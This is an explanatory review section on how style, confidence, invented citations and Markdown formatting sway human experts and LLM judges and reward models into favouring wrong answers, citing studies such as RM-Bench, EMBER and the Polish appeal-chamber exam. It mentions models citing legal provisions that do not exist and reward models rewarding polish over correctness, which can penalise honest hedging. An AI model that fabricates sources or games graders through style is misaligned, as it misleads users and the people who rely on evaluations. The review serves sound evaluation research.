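In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 American crowd workers with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of the research described in two published abstracts, one about food-sharing among foragers and one about job seekers with criminal records. He added a sentence to the end of one abstract, chosen at random. The sentence was about a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and included an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The addition was itself a flaw, because neither abstract mentioned these effects and the equation's symbols did not correspond to anything in the text.

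Participants rated each abstract from 0 to 100. The table shows how much higher they rated the one with the equation. The approximate 95% intervals are calculated from Eriksson's averages and standard deviations.

| Field of degree | People | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
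| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

The abstracts came from anthropology and sociology, so participants with degrees in the humanities or social science were probably closer to the subject, yet the equation impressed them more than it impressed the scientists and engineers. Being able to evaluate the equation seems to have mattered more than knowing the subject. General research experience didn't help either, since the effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

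But the people with technical degrees did not clearly penalise the equation either. If they had recognised it as nonsense, we would expect them to rate the abstract lower, but their average fell by only 1.3 points. They may have noticed the problem and thought it minor, or skipped over the sentence; Eriksson did not ask. He also points out that the groups may differ in ways other than mathematical training, and participants reported their own degrees. They earned $0.50 for about five minutes' work, conditions very different from those in which specialists normally read.

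### The Dr. Fox lecture

A demonstration from 1973 is often cited as proof that a good performance can fool educated people. Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly had an actor lecture on mathematical game theory in medical education. *The Dr. Fox Effect* (Knight, 1977) reports that they presented him as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour, and filled his script with contradictions, errors of logic and meaningless references. He delivered it with warmth and humour to 55 people in three groups, including psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. Each group gave more favourable than unfavourable responses, and nobody recognised the talk as nonsense.

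The listeners were experts, but not in game theory. The experiment shows that professional training in one field doesn't guarantee that someone will recognise nonsense in another. Because it had no dull version of the lecture, no version with sensible content and no audience of mathematicians, it can't show whether the lively delivery made the listeners miss the nonsense, or whether specialists would have noticed it.

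A follow-up experiment varied both content and delivery. According to the part of its summary reproduced in Discover's *Boys and girls please open your textbooks to page 69*, 207 students rated a lecture and took a 26-question test. Lectures that covered more material got higher ratings when the delivery was dull, but not when it was lively. But students also scored higher on the test after lively lectures, so they had some reason to prefer them. Knight cites a 1976 experiment by Williams and Ware that also found no relation between ratings and content when the lecture was highly expressive.

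In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, Peer and Babad (2014) showed the original recording of the Doctor Fox lecture to several groups of students and again got favourable ratings. They tested whether the students were agreeing with whatever the questionnaire put to them, did not know the subject or were deferring to a supposed world authority, and the effect appeared in every group. But although the students enjoyed the lecture, they did not believe they had learned anything when asked directly. The professionals in the 1973 study may have felt the same way.

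### Examiners and well-written legal judgments

The audience in the Dr. Fox experiment lacked the relevant expertise, but the examiners in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) had it. The researchers entered three language models in the 2025 qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote a judgment on the same case. The official examining committee marked the three judgments, as did OpenAI's GPT-4o, which received the marking criteria and a correct legal analysis.

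| Model that wrote the judgment | Substance (out of 90), committee | Substance, GPT-4o | Language (out of 10), committee | Language, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 80 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 | 82 | 7 | 8 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a smaller Polish model) | 5 | 77 | 3 | 8 |

A pass required at least 50 points in total and no fundamental errors. The committee failed all three texts, while GPT-4o would have given each at least 85 points. They disagreed most over the use of legal provisions, for which the committee gave every text 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave every text 28. Among other faults, the models had cited provisions that do not exist, and GPT-4.1 had raised a legal problem that was not part of the case.

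The committee's first reaction is more relevant here than its marks. According to Karp and colleagues, the texts at first seemed legally sound even to the examiners, and the flaws became clear only on closer reading. One examiner commented that GPT-4.1's judgment "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". This suggests that polish can mislead specialists at first, but that they can correct themselves if they keep reading. However, the examiners were recalling first impressions that nobody had recorded. Nobody gave them a plainly written version of the same judgments either, so we can't calculate a detection gap.

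The examiners also knew that language models had written the texts. Karp and colleagues had wanted to conceal this, but rules on the secrecy of exam questions made it impossible. The examiners said the texts were so unlike human work that knowing the source did not influence them. Even so, knowing it may have made them more suspicious than a lawyer who comes across such a text without being told its source.

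The results for Bielik suggest that polish doesn't explain GPT-4o's high marks. The committee found Bielik's text so terse that it was incomprehensible and gave its language 3 out of 10, yet GPT-4o gave it almost as many points for substance as it gave the two better-written texts. GPT-4o may have been lenient with anything that resembled a judgment. It is also an old model by now, and we can't conclude much about LLM judges in general from one case with three texts.

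### What "expert" means in each study

The word covers very different people in these studies, and few of the comparisons keep the content the same.

| Study | Who counted as an expert | Did they specialise in what they judged? | Did the content stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues | The authors | Not necessarily | No, each tone came with a new answer |
| Wu and Aji | People with a master's degree and two tutorials on the task | Not necessarily | No, each kind of answer was written separately |
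| Weisberg and colleagues | Neuroscience experts | Yes, in the added material | Apart from the added neuroscience |
| Väth and colleagues | People who reported advanced qualifications in neuroscience or a related field | Yes, in the added material | Apart from the added neuroscience |
| Eriksson | People with postgraduate degrees in technical fields | In the mathematics, but not in the research | Apart from the added equation |
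| Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly | Professionals in mental health and education | No | Only one version |
| Karp and colleagues | The official examining committee | Yes | Only one version |

Subject knowledge and task training should help in different ways. Someone who knows that water boils at about 70 °C on Everest can reject the 85 °C in the pasta answer without looking anything up. Someone with task training may know nothing about boiling points but remember to check every figure. A general degree may provide neither the knowledge nor the training. Researchers who check answers they helped produce know what kind of fault to look for, which an outside expert would not.

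Weisberg and colleagues, Väth and colleagues, and Eriksson come closest to measuring whether experts are swayed less. All three studies suggest that people resist decoration they are qualified to judge. None varied tone, fluency or layout alone, and none counted how often experts caught a planted error.

Such a comparison needs a lot of expert judgments, because it estimates a difference between two gaps. To distinguish the crowd's 20-point gap in the invented example from the experts' 7-point gap, with an 80% chance of success at the 5% level, the number of independent judgments per condition is roughly

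n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.73 × 0.27) / (0.20 − 0.07)² ≈ 350

That means about 700 expert judgments of wrong answers alone. In the experiment by Väth and colleagues, the 84 people with the most expertise each rated at most two bad explanations, which makes at most 168 ratings.

### Time and access to sources

Experts' apparent advantage could come partly from having more time. Hosking and colleagues could presumably take as long as they needed, while their crowd raters probably had little time for each output. The Polish examiners overcame their first impression by reading more closely. If they had been paid by the item and had stopped after three minutes, they might have passed some of the texts. A crowd rater with enough time and a copy of the relevant statute might have noticed that a cited article doesn't exist.

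However, more time and better pay may not be enough without the right knowledge or sources. Readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment earned more for correct judgments but still caught far fewer errors after the model's training.

A search engine helps only people who use it. Everyone in Kim and colleagues' experiment could search the internet, but wrong AI answers still misled many of them. Experts may have less need to search because they know more, but they may also search too little. Väth and colleagues cite research showing that experts tend to overestimate what they know about their own field. An expert who feels sure of a half-remembered figure could accept a polished error that a cautious novice would have checked.

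## Do LLM judges favour wrong answers that sound certain?

GPT-4o marked the Polish judgments generously, but that result covers one old model and three texts. Yin and colleagues tested three newer judges, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 26B, on far more material. Each judge saw a question with one right and one wrong answer and had to choose the right one, with instructions to focus on factual correctness.

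Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, had rewritten both answers so that the style always favoured the wrong one. There were 500 pairs for each of three manipulations:

- **Confidence.** The wrong answer states its claim with complete certainty but cites nothing, as in "It is an indisputable fact that hair and nails grow posthumously." The right answer is supposed to sound unsure.
- **Authority.** The wrong answer gains one or two invented citations and some academic jargon, while the right answer is supposed to stay bare.
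- **Formatting.** The wrong answer is a maths solution with typeset equations, labelled steps and a boxed result, and the right answer is plain text.

The questions for the confidence and authority pairs came from TruthfulQA, a public benchmark built around popular misconceptions. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer.

| Style of the wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
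|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive wording | 99.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Invented citations | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |
| Professional formatting | 97.6% | 95.2% | 91.2% |

The judges rarely chose a wrong answer because it was worded assertively. Opus chose the wrong answer in only 5 of the 500 confidence pairs, but in 106 of the authority pairs. Gemma did so in 245 authority pairs, about as often as it would have by guessing. A judge could also get that score by recognising half of the right answers and following the citation in the remaining pairs. The judges also did well on the formatting pairs, where they could check an answer by redoing the calculation.

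### How much of the failure comes from style?

Yin and colleagues do not report how accurately the judges chose between the same pairs before Llama rewrote them, so we can't calculate how much the style reduced their accuracy. If Gemma would have chosen correctly in 90% of the original authority pairs, the rewriting lowered its accuracy by 39 percentage points. If it would have chosen correctly in only 60%, the drop was 9 points, and its low score mostly reflects an inability to identify the correct answers.

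Opus and Gemma chose correctly in 99.0% and 92.8% of the confidence pairs, which come from the same benchmark as the authority pairs. Unless the authority pairs used much harder questions, a lack of knowledge probably explains only a small part of the failures on them. But the comparison is imperfect, because a confident phrase like "indisputable fact" may make a wrong answer easier to spot.

It is also unclear which part of the rewriting caused the losses. Llama rewrote both answers in each pair, and the published examples don't always match their descriptions. One right answer in the authority set ends with "not totally sure though", so hesitation may have contributed to the losses attributed to citations. In the confidence set, the example of a hedged right answer says without hedging that nothing in particular happens to hair and fingernails after death. If many of the hedged answers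 contained no hedge, the 99.0% overstates how well Opus judges hesitant answers. Yin and colleagues checked 50 pairs of each kind by hand and found that the rewrites read naturally and kept the facts.

The invented citations also add false evidence. The cited answers were probably longer, because Llama was told to write two to four sentences for a cited answer and one for an assertive answer.

Finally, the judges' training data may have included TruthfulQA's questions and answers. A model trained on many corrections of a popular myth can reject it however confidently someone states it. It may do worse with an obscure false figure that nobody has debunked, like the 85 °C in the pasta answer.

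### Warnings and self-critique

Yin and colleagues tried two remedies that require no further training. The first adds a warning about the bias to the judge's instructions. For authority bias, the warning states that fake citations and jargon do not make an answer more correct, and that the judge should not mark an answer down for sounding unsure. The second is self-critique, in which the judge analyses whether bias influenced its first choice and then chooses again.

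| Pairs and judge | Standard instructions | With a warning | With self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority, Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| Authority, gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Authority, Gemma 4 | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| Confidence, Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Confidence, gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Confidence, Gemma 4 | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% |
| Formatting, Opus 4.6 | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
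| Formatting, gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| Formatting, Gemma 4 | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% |

The warning helped most against citations. Self-critique did better against formatting, where the warning slightly lowered every judge's accuracy. Yin and colleagues also tried a model that other researchers had trained to detect bias in judges. It improved all three authority scores but lowered five of the other six, probably because its training had covered different biases.

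The gains from the warning are hard to interpret, because the answer with the citation is always wrong. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would score 100% without checking any facts. Adding pairs in which the right answer has the citation would show whether a judge was doing this.

Another experiment, in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, shows that this risk is real. Judges looked for out-of-date documents using an incomplete record, and relying on it made them miss some faults. When warned that the record was incomplete, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of the faults they had been missing, but their false alarms also rose back to about the level seen without the record. They seem to have switched from trusting the record to ignoring it, instead of deciding case by case when to trust it. The test had only 24 pairs, so the exact size of the change is uncertain.

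A user who doesn't know which bias to expect may also gain less from asking the judge to check for bias. When Yin and colleagues asked Opus to look for "any systematic bias" in its choice, its accuracy on the authority pairs rose only from 78.8% to 80.8%. When they listed all seven biases in the study without identifying which one applied, accuracy reached 84.4%, as high as when they named the right one.

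### Recognising a false claim and choosing it anyway

Of the 106 authority pairs that Opus got wrong, the warning corrected 62 and self-critique only 28. The warning's overall score implies that it also introduced three new mistakes, while self-critique introduced none. Yin and colleagues report that self-critique corrected so few because the critic typically flagged the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still labelled the original choice unbiased. They don't give a count of these cases.

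In their example, the question is what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism in *The Lancet* confirmed. The right answer says there is no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and the wrong one says that Wakefield documented a link in 1998. The critic identified the paper as fraudulent and later retracted. But it concluded that the judge had probably preferred the wrong answer because it addressed the question more directly, which would not be authority bias. Given this analysis, the model chose the wrong answer again.

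The first choice may have been either an outweighed error or a missed one. The critic was given only the judge's choice, not the reasons for it, so its account of those reasons is a guess. The error was missed if the model had information about the fraud but did not use it the first time, much as people who know about Noah still answer the question about Moses. The second choice is more clearly an outweighed error, because by then the model had been given the critic's analysis, which mentioned the fraud.

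The example is awkward, though, because Wakefield's paper is real and the question assumes that it confirmed something. A judge could read the wrong answer as a fair description of what the paper claimed. That reading isn't possible when the study is invented, such as one showing that phones die if charged past 100%.

The wording of the self-critique prompt may also have limited its success. The critic had to decide whether bias had influenced the judge's choice, and to answer "No" unless the evidence was clear. It could identify an answer as false and still lack clear evidence that bias had led the judge to choose it. Prompting the critic to check each answer's claims might correct more mistakes, but Yin and colleagues did not test this.

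### Doubt costs more than certainty gains

EMBER, an earlier benchmark described in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), includes the unaltered pairs that Yin and colleagues left out. GPT-4o added a phrase of certainty, a phrase of doubt or nothing to each answer in 823 pairs, giving nine combinations. The phrases were ones language models often use, such as "I'm not sure". The researchers checked the edits by hand, then asked five models of the time to choose the correct answer from each pair.

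| Judge | Both plain | Right plain, wrong certain | Right hedged, wrong plain | Right hedged, wrong certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 84.1% | 46.8% | 52.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 81.7% | 58.0% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 90.4% | 72.0% | 75.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 93.9% | 86.3% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 95.1% | 88.3% | 90.3% |

All five judges became slightly more accurate when only the wrong answer was made to sound certain. Hedging only the right answer lowered their accuracy by between 5 and 30 points. These results suggest that when a hesitant right answer loses to a confident wrong one, it loses because of its own hesitation.

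Some of the phrases were clumsy, which may have made the judges less likely to favour the answers. One answer reads "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds." A naturally assertive answer might do better.

In a second EMBER test, the judges saw one answer at a time, along with a reference answer, and marked it correct or incorrect. Because the test included both right and wrong answers, we can calculate d′ and c. The figures below are for 1,000 answers that GPT-4 wrote, of which 156 were wrong.

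| Judge | Phrase added | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Certainty | 83.3% | 8.8% | 2.32 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | None | 82.1% | 7.3% | 2.37 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | Doubt | 88.6% | 26.3% | 1.84 | −0.29 |
| Llama 3 8B | Certainty | 61.6% | 9.9% | 1.58 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 46.8% | 5.0% | 1.56 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3 8B | Doubt | 87.2% | 52.2% | 1.08 | −0.60 |

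Phrases of certainty did not hide errors here either. Phrases of doubt made both judges much more likely to call an answer wrong, so they caught more errors but also rejected far more correct answers. Their d′ fell as well, which means the hedges also made them worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The effect varied with the judge and the material. GPT-4 Turbo showed no consistent bias against hedged answers, and GPT-4o's false alarm rate rose only from 11.1% to 17.7% on answers by Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

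Tone barely affected human raters. Nine proficient English speakers, three for each version, judged 100 of the answers with the same kind of reference answer that the LLM judges had. They were right 87.3% of the time with phrases of certainty, 87.3% with plain wording and 87.0% with phrases of doubt. The participants in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment did respond to doubt, but they had no reference answer. Having a reference answer may remove most of the effect of tone on people, although it did not stop the LLM judges from being swayed.

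This bias can reverse a comparison between models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the stronger of two GPT models won 58.6% of comparisons when neither expressed doubt. With phrases of doubt added to its answers, it won 22.8%. A developer who chose models by such scores would select against those that honestly express uncertainty. Warning the judges that the phrases might be misleading, or having them reason step by step, reduced the bias but did not remove it.

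Later studies suggest that models newer than those of 2024 still penalise hedging, though these studies measure ratings of quality, not the detection of errors. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, had seven language models rate answers to job interview questions. Confident answers averaged 3.28 out of 5, and hedged answers with equivalent content averaged 2.61, about 20% lower. An interviewer might reasonably want a confident candidate, so part of that penalty may reflect a judgment about who suits the job.

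*Style over Substance? Linguistic Bias in LLM-based Peer Review* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and longer texts. Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 machine learning papers in a more confident and a less confident style. Six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then reviewed each version separately. Confidence had a strong and consistent effect across the reviewers, much larger than the effect of making the English sound native or non-native.

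The less confident rewrites changed the papers' wording more than the more confident ones did. The original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 13.6 in the less confident versions and 0.8 in the more confident ones. Words that stress certainty changed less, from 1.9 per 1,000 words in the originals to 3.2 in the more confident versions and 0.7 in the less confident ones. The difference in scores may therefore come more from judges penalising heavy hedging than from judges rewarding bold claims.

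### When a hedge is part of the claim

Macharla Vasu and colleagues told Opus 5 to change how cautiously each claim sounded but not its scope or evidence. Their own examples show that these are hard to separate. The confident version of one sentence describes a method that changes a paper's style "while preserving" its content, and the less confident version says "while seeking to preserve" it. A method that only tries to preserve content is less useful than one that succeeds, so a reviewer could fairly give the less confident version a lower score.

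In their automatic checks, the rewrites were very close to the originals. On AlignScore, which measures factual consistency and has a maximum of 1, the confident versions scored 0.965 and the less confident ones 0.895. The lower score rose to 0.935 once the researchers removed the hedges and the words that stress certainty. But a score averaged over a whole paper could easily miss one important qualification.

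Removing a caveat can affect LLM judges more than adding a hedge. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied an AI research assistant for a historical archive. A search for documents from 1920 returned "Found 20 document(s)", with no indication that the tool stopped at 20 and that the archive held 4,772. Jeffries showed LLM judges false answers based on incomplete reports like this, such as the claim that the archive held exactly 20. For three kinds of omission, the judges accepted the false answers all 90 times, but rejected the same answers all 90 times when the reports included the missing details.

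The judges could not know what the shorter report left out. An experimenter who deletes caveats to make an answer sound confident may also remove facts that judges cannot know are missing.

### What happens inside the judge

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, looked for the source of such effects in the model's internal calculations. They first measured how seven judges scored 4,500 answers on a 1-to-10 scale before and after changes meant to leave the facts alone. These changes included adding citations and scholarly vocabulary, but not assertive wording itself.

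Unfavourable cues lowered the judges' scores much more than favourable cues raised them. Llama 3.1 8B gave the original answers an average of 5.84. Adding a plausible citation barely changed this (5.86), and scholarly vocabulary raised it slightly (6.01). Inserting "citation needed" markers and a note that no source supported the claims lowered it to 5.05. Across the seven judges, favourable cues raised the average score by 0.02 to 0.24 points, and unfavourable ones lowered it by 0.36 to 0.94.

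Yin and colleagues' judges often chose wrong answers that had a citation, even though a citation adds so little to an answer's score. This may be partly because the judges had to choose between two answers, and Llama had made the right one sound casual or unsure. A small advantage can also decide the choice when a judge would score both answers about equally. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) suggests that citations can also count against an answer. Its median LLM judge from 2026 kept its verdict 89% of the time when the worse of two responses gained a citation, but only 31% of the time when the better one did.

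Xu and colleagues also asked people whether the changes had affected the content. Six computer science graduate students compared 500 pairs of original and reworded answers, half with changes in length and half with changes in vocabulary or emotional tone. On a scale where 3 means equivalent, they rated factual consistency at 3.01 and 3.02. In a further check, three graduate students gave the answers with changed citations 3.04 for factual consistency and 2.96 for overall quality. So the judges' lower scores don't seem to reflect a loss that people would notice. However, the judge models scored each version alone, while students comparing two nearly identical texts could see that only the citations or notes differed, which may have encouraged them to answer "equivalent".

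To look inside a judge, Xu and colleagues recorded its hidden state, the long list of numbers that represents the text at each stage of processing. They compared the hidden states for original and altered answers and found that each type of cue tended to shift the numbers in a characteristic direction. They then added or subtracted that shift themselves:

h′ = h + α × v

Here h is the hidden state, v is the direction associated with the cue, and α sets the size and sign of the shift. Adding the shift while the model read an unaltered answer reproduced the biased score. Subtracting it while the model read an altered answer returned the score to near normal. Random shifts of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect, so the result depends on the direction of the shift, not just on disturbing the model.

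The shift also helped predict when a cue would lower a score by at least one point. On three benchmarks not used to find the directions, the prediction had an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a language model given only the text. But Xu and colleagues found the directions from cases in which the score changed markedly, and they tested the pushes on three kinds of unfavourable cue. The method also requires access to a model's internal state, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give to users of their commercial models.

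These cues changed scores even though the wording of the answers stayed the same. But Xu and colleagues did not compare right answers with wrong ones, so their results can't show whether the cues make a judge miss errors or only outweigh the errors it detects.

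## Do LLM judges favour wrong answers with better formatting?

The judges that Yin and colleagues tested chose the right answer in more than 90% of the pairs in which formatting favoured the wrong one. But the questions were maths problems, which a capable judge can solve for itself. Reward models, most of which score answers without writing out any reasoning, did much worse on a broader benchmark. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested nearly 40 of them on pairs of right and wrong answers about general knowledge, code, maths and safety.

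Only the general-knowledge part, called "chat", contains planted errors. Liu and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. They took 519 questions from AlpacaEval, a public set of chatbot prompts, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer them.
2. They had GPT-4o insert an error into each answer, after showing it 23 examples. In one example, the human knee gains a "middle cruciate ligament", which does not exist.
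3. Human annotators checked that the original answer was correct and that the altered one contained the error. Liu and colleagues dropped the question if either answer failed, which left 183 questions.
4. GPT-4o's answers were detailed and used Markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold type and lists. GPT-4o removed the Markdown to make a plain version, then summarised the plain version to make a concise one.

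The paper's table of statistics lists 129 chat questions instead of 183, but the results fit the larger number. For example, one model's score of 33.88% is 186 out of 549, or three comparisons for each of 183 questions. With 129 questions there would be 387 comparisons, and no whole number out of 387 gives that percentage.

For code and maths, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o attempt each problem several times and kept one right and one wrong attempt. The safety part tests whether a model prefers responses that refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones, so it provides little evidence about factual errors.

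### Nine pairings of style

Liu and colleagues pair three styles of the right answer with three styles of the wrong one, and group the nine pairings into three levels of difficulty.

| Style of the right answer | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed, plain | Wrong answer detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed, plain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed, Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

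The wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the Hard pairings, which are the style-conflict pairs, and the right answer has it in the Easy ones. The accuracy at each level is the average of its three cells.

The paper's introductory example shows how style can outweigh accuracy. A reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead until someone looks. The thought experiment illustrates superposition, in which something is in several states at once, and not entanglement, which links the states of two particles.

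| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Right: illustrates "quantum superposition" | 4.48 |
| Wrong: the same sentence with "quantum entanglement" | 4.47 |
| Wrong: the same again, plus a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics | 4.66 |

A reward model scores each answer separately, so we can split the result into a penalty for the error and a bonus for the extra clause:

right short answer − wrong long answer = error penalty − length bonus = 0.01 − 0.19 = −0.18

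The error barely changed the score even without the extra clause, so this is closer to the model missing the error than to the extra clause outweighing it. If the error had lowered the score by 0.10, the model would clearly have detected it, but the longer answer would still have scored higher.

The example doesn't show whether the extra clause also hid the error. To test this as we did with Wu and Aji's ratings, we would need a fourth answer that adds the same clause to the correct sentence. In the table of pairings, the equivalent test is whether accuracy falls from the concise Normal cell to the Markdown one. Liu and colleagues' results tables average the three Normal cells, so they don't show whether it does.

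### What the reward models of 2024 preferred

The table compares the averages across all four subjects with the results for chat alone. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | Easy, all | Normal, all | Hard, all | Easy, chat | Normal, chat | Hard, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% |
| Nemotron-340B | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 86.2% | 75.4% | 52.1% |
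| SOLAR-10.7B | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 72.9% | 82.7% | 80.3% |

Skywork-Reward had the highest overall score, yet in the chat part it chose the wrong answer in two-thirds of the Hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate formatting. Its average was raised by very good safety results in every style. Without safety, its Hard average would be 31%. Of the 36 models with chat results, 29 scored below 50% on Hard pairs, which is worse than guessing. Four models, including SOLAR, did better on Hard pairs than on Easy ones, which means they favoured the plainer style.

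We can roughly separate the influence of correctness from that of style by assuming that each adds a fixed amount to the difference between two scores:

z(Easy) = a + b

z(Hard) = a − b

Here z again converts a share into standard deviations, a is the weight of correctness, and b is the weight of style. In the chat results, style outweighed correctness for Skywork-Reward (a = 0.60, b = 1.02). The two weights were about equal for Nemotron (0.57 and 0.52), and style counted slightly against the more elaborate answer for SOLAR (0.73 and −0.12). The model is crude because it treats all three pairings at each level alike.

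In most of its failures in the chat part, Skywork-Reward seems to have penalised the planted error, but by less than it rewarded the style. When both answers had the same style, it scored the right one higher in 80% of pairs, so it usually gave errors some penalty.

### Where the preference comes from

Liu and colleagues also tested four reward models that other researchers had trained from the same 13-billion-parameter model, each on 60,000 preferences from a different source. These are the models' results in the chat part.

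| Source of the preferences | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (human choices between assistant replies) | 61.2% | 59.7% | 52.8% |
| Stack Exchange | 89.1% | 67.2% | 20.2% |
| Nectar | 74.5% | 48.1% | 15.9% |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 87.6% | 54.3% | 12.6% |

The results depended heavily on the source of the preferences. The model trained on Chatbot Arena votes could barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones when their styles matched, and it almost always chose by style when they differed. The HH-RLHF model was much less affected by style, but it wasn't good at finding errors either.

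The preference can also pass to models trained with these scores. Liu and colleagues compared four language models trained with these reward models. The language models whose reward models did better on Hard chat pairs lost less of their score when an evaluation corrected for length and Markdown. Four models are too few to establish how strong the relationship is.

Scoring each quality separately did not solve the problem. Nemotron-340B rates correctness and verbosity independently, but its correctness scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only in the safety part. In maths and code, the scores of right and wrong answers largely overlapped.

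### How much of the effect is formatting?

RM-Bench changes much more than formatting. The average lengths of the chat answers, in tokens, show how much.

| | Concise | Detailed, plain | Detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 40 | 351 | 423 |
| Wrong answer | 40 | 406 | 489 |

Two of the three Hard pairings set a right answer of about 40 tokens against a wrong one at least ten times as long. The long answer contains a false statement, but it also contains a lot of material that the short one omits and that a user might reasonably want. Only the pairing of a detailed right answer in plain text with a detailed wrong one in Markdown comes close to testing formatting. Even there, the wrong answer is 39% longer on average, partly because of the markup and partly because wrong answers are longer than right ones in both detailed styles.

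GPT-4o also changed the content when it was supposed to change only the formatting. The Markdown answer about Schrödinger's cat describes the Geiger counter, the poison and the hammer, but the plain version mentions none of them. GPT-4o's summaries could also leave out an error. In an example from the code part, the task is to round halves away from zero, and the wrong answer uses a Python function that doesn't. Both detailed versions include the false claim that it does, but the concise version omits it. A grader could reject the detailed versions more readily because of this extra error.

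RM-Bench is therefore strong evidence that many reward models of 2024 gave more weight to the combination of length, detail and formatting than to correctness, but it doesn't show how much formatting contributed.

### The same content in Markdown and in prose

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) isolates formatting better and uses general-purpose LLM judges. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions twice, once in Markdown and once in plain prose. Five judges saw each pair in both orders and could choose either answer or declare a tie. The two answers were meant to have the same content, so the correct verdict was always a tie.

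Soumik measured the preference as

bias = share of verdicts for Markdown − share of verdicts for prose

so 1 means that a judge always chose Markdown, −1 that it always chose prose, and 0 that it favoured neither. The experiments ran between April and June 2025.

| Subject | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and reasoning | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
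| Coding | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| Factual questions | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Following instructions | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Creative writing | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.45 |
| All | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Four of the five judges clearly preferred Markdown overall, and Claude chose it every time for maths and factual questions. The preference was much weaker for creative writing, where headings and bullet points are often out of place. Some of the preference may therefore be reasonable, since structure can make technical answers easier to use. Each subject has only ten questions, so small differences between cells mean little.

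Length had a smaller and less consistent effect. When one answer was a padded version of the other, the judges' bias towards the longer one ranged from 0.44 for Llama to −0.12 for Claude. The order of two identical answers had little effect.

To check whether people also prefer Markdown, Soumik and one volunteer each looked at 30 of the pairs and chose the answer they would rather read and use. They picked the Markdown answer 63% and 50% of the time, an average of 57%. On the same pairs, the rate was 97% for Gemini Pro, 90% for Gemini Flash, 83% for Claude, 73% for Llama and 53% for GPT-4o.

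The gap between people and most of the judges looks real, but the study had only two human annotators, one of whom had designed it. They agreed on only 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance. The percentages also understate Llama's preference for Markdown, because it declared many ties. It chose prose in only 3% of the pairs, so when it didn't declare a tie, it almost always chose Markdown.

### A preference is not yet a missed error

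Soumik planted no errors in these pairs, so the results do not give a detection gap. When two answers have the same content, a judge has little besides presentation to go on, and a very slight preference can decide every pair. Claude's score of 1.00 on factual questions therefore shows that its preference was consistent, but not how strong it was.

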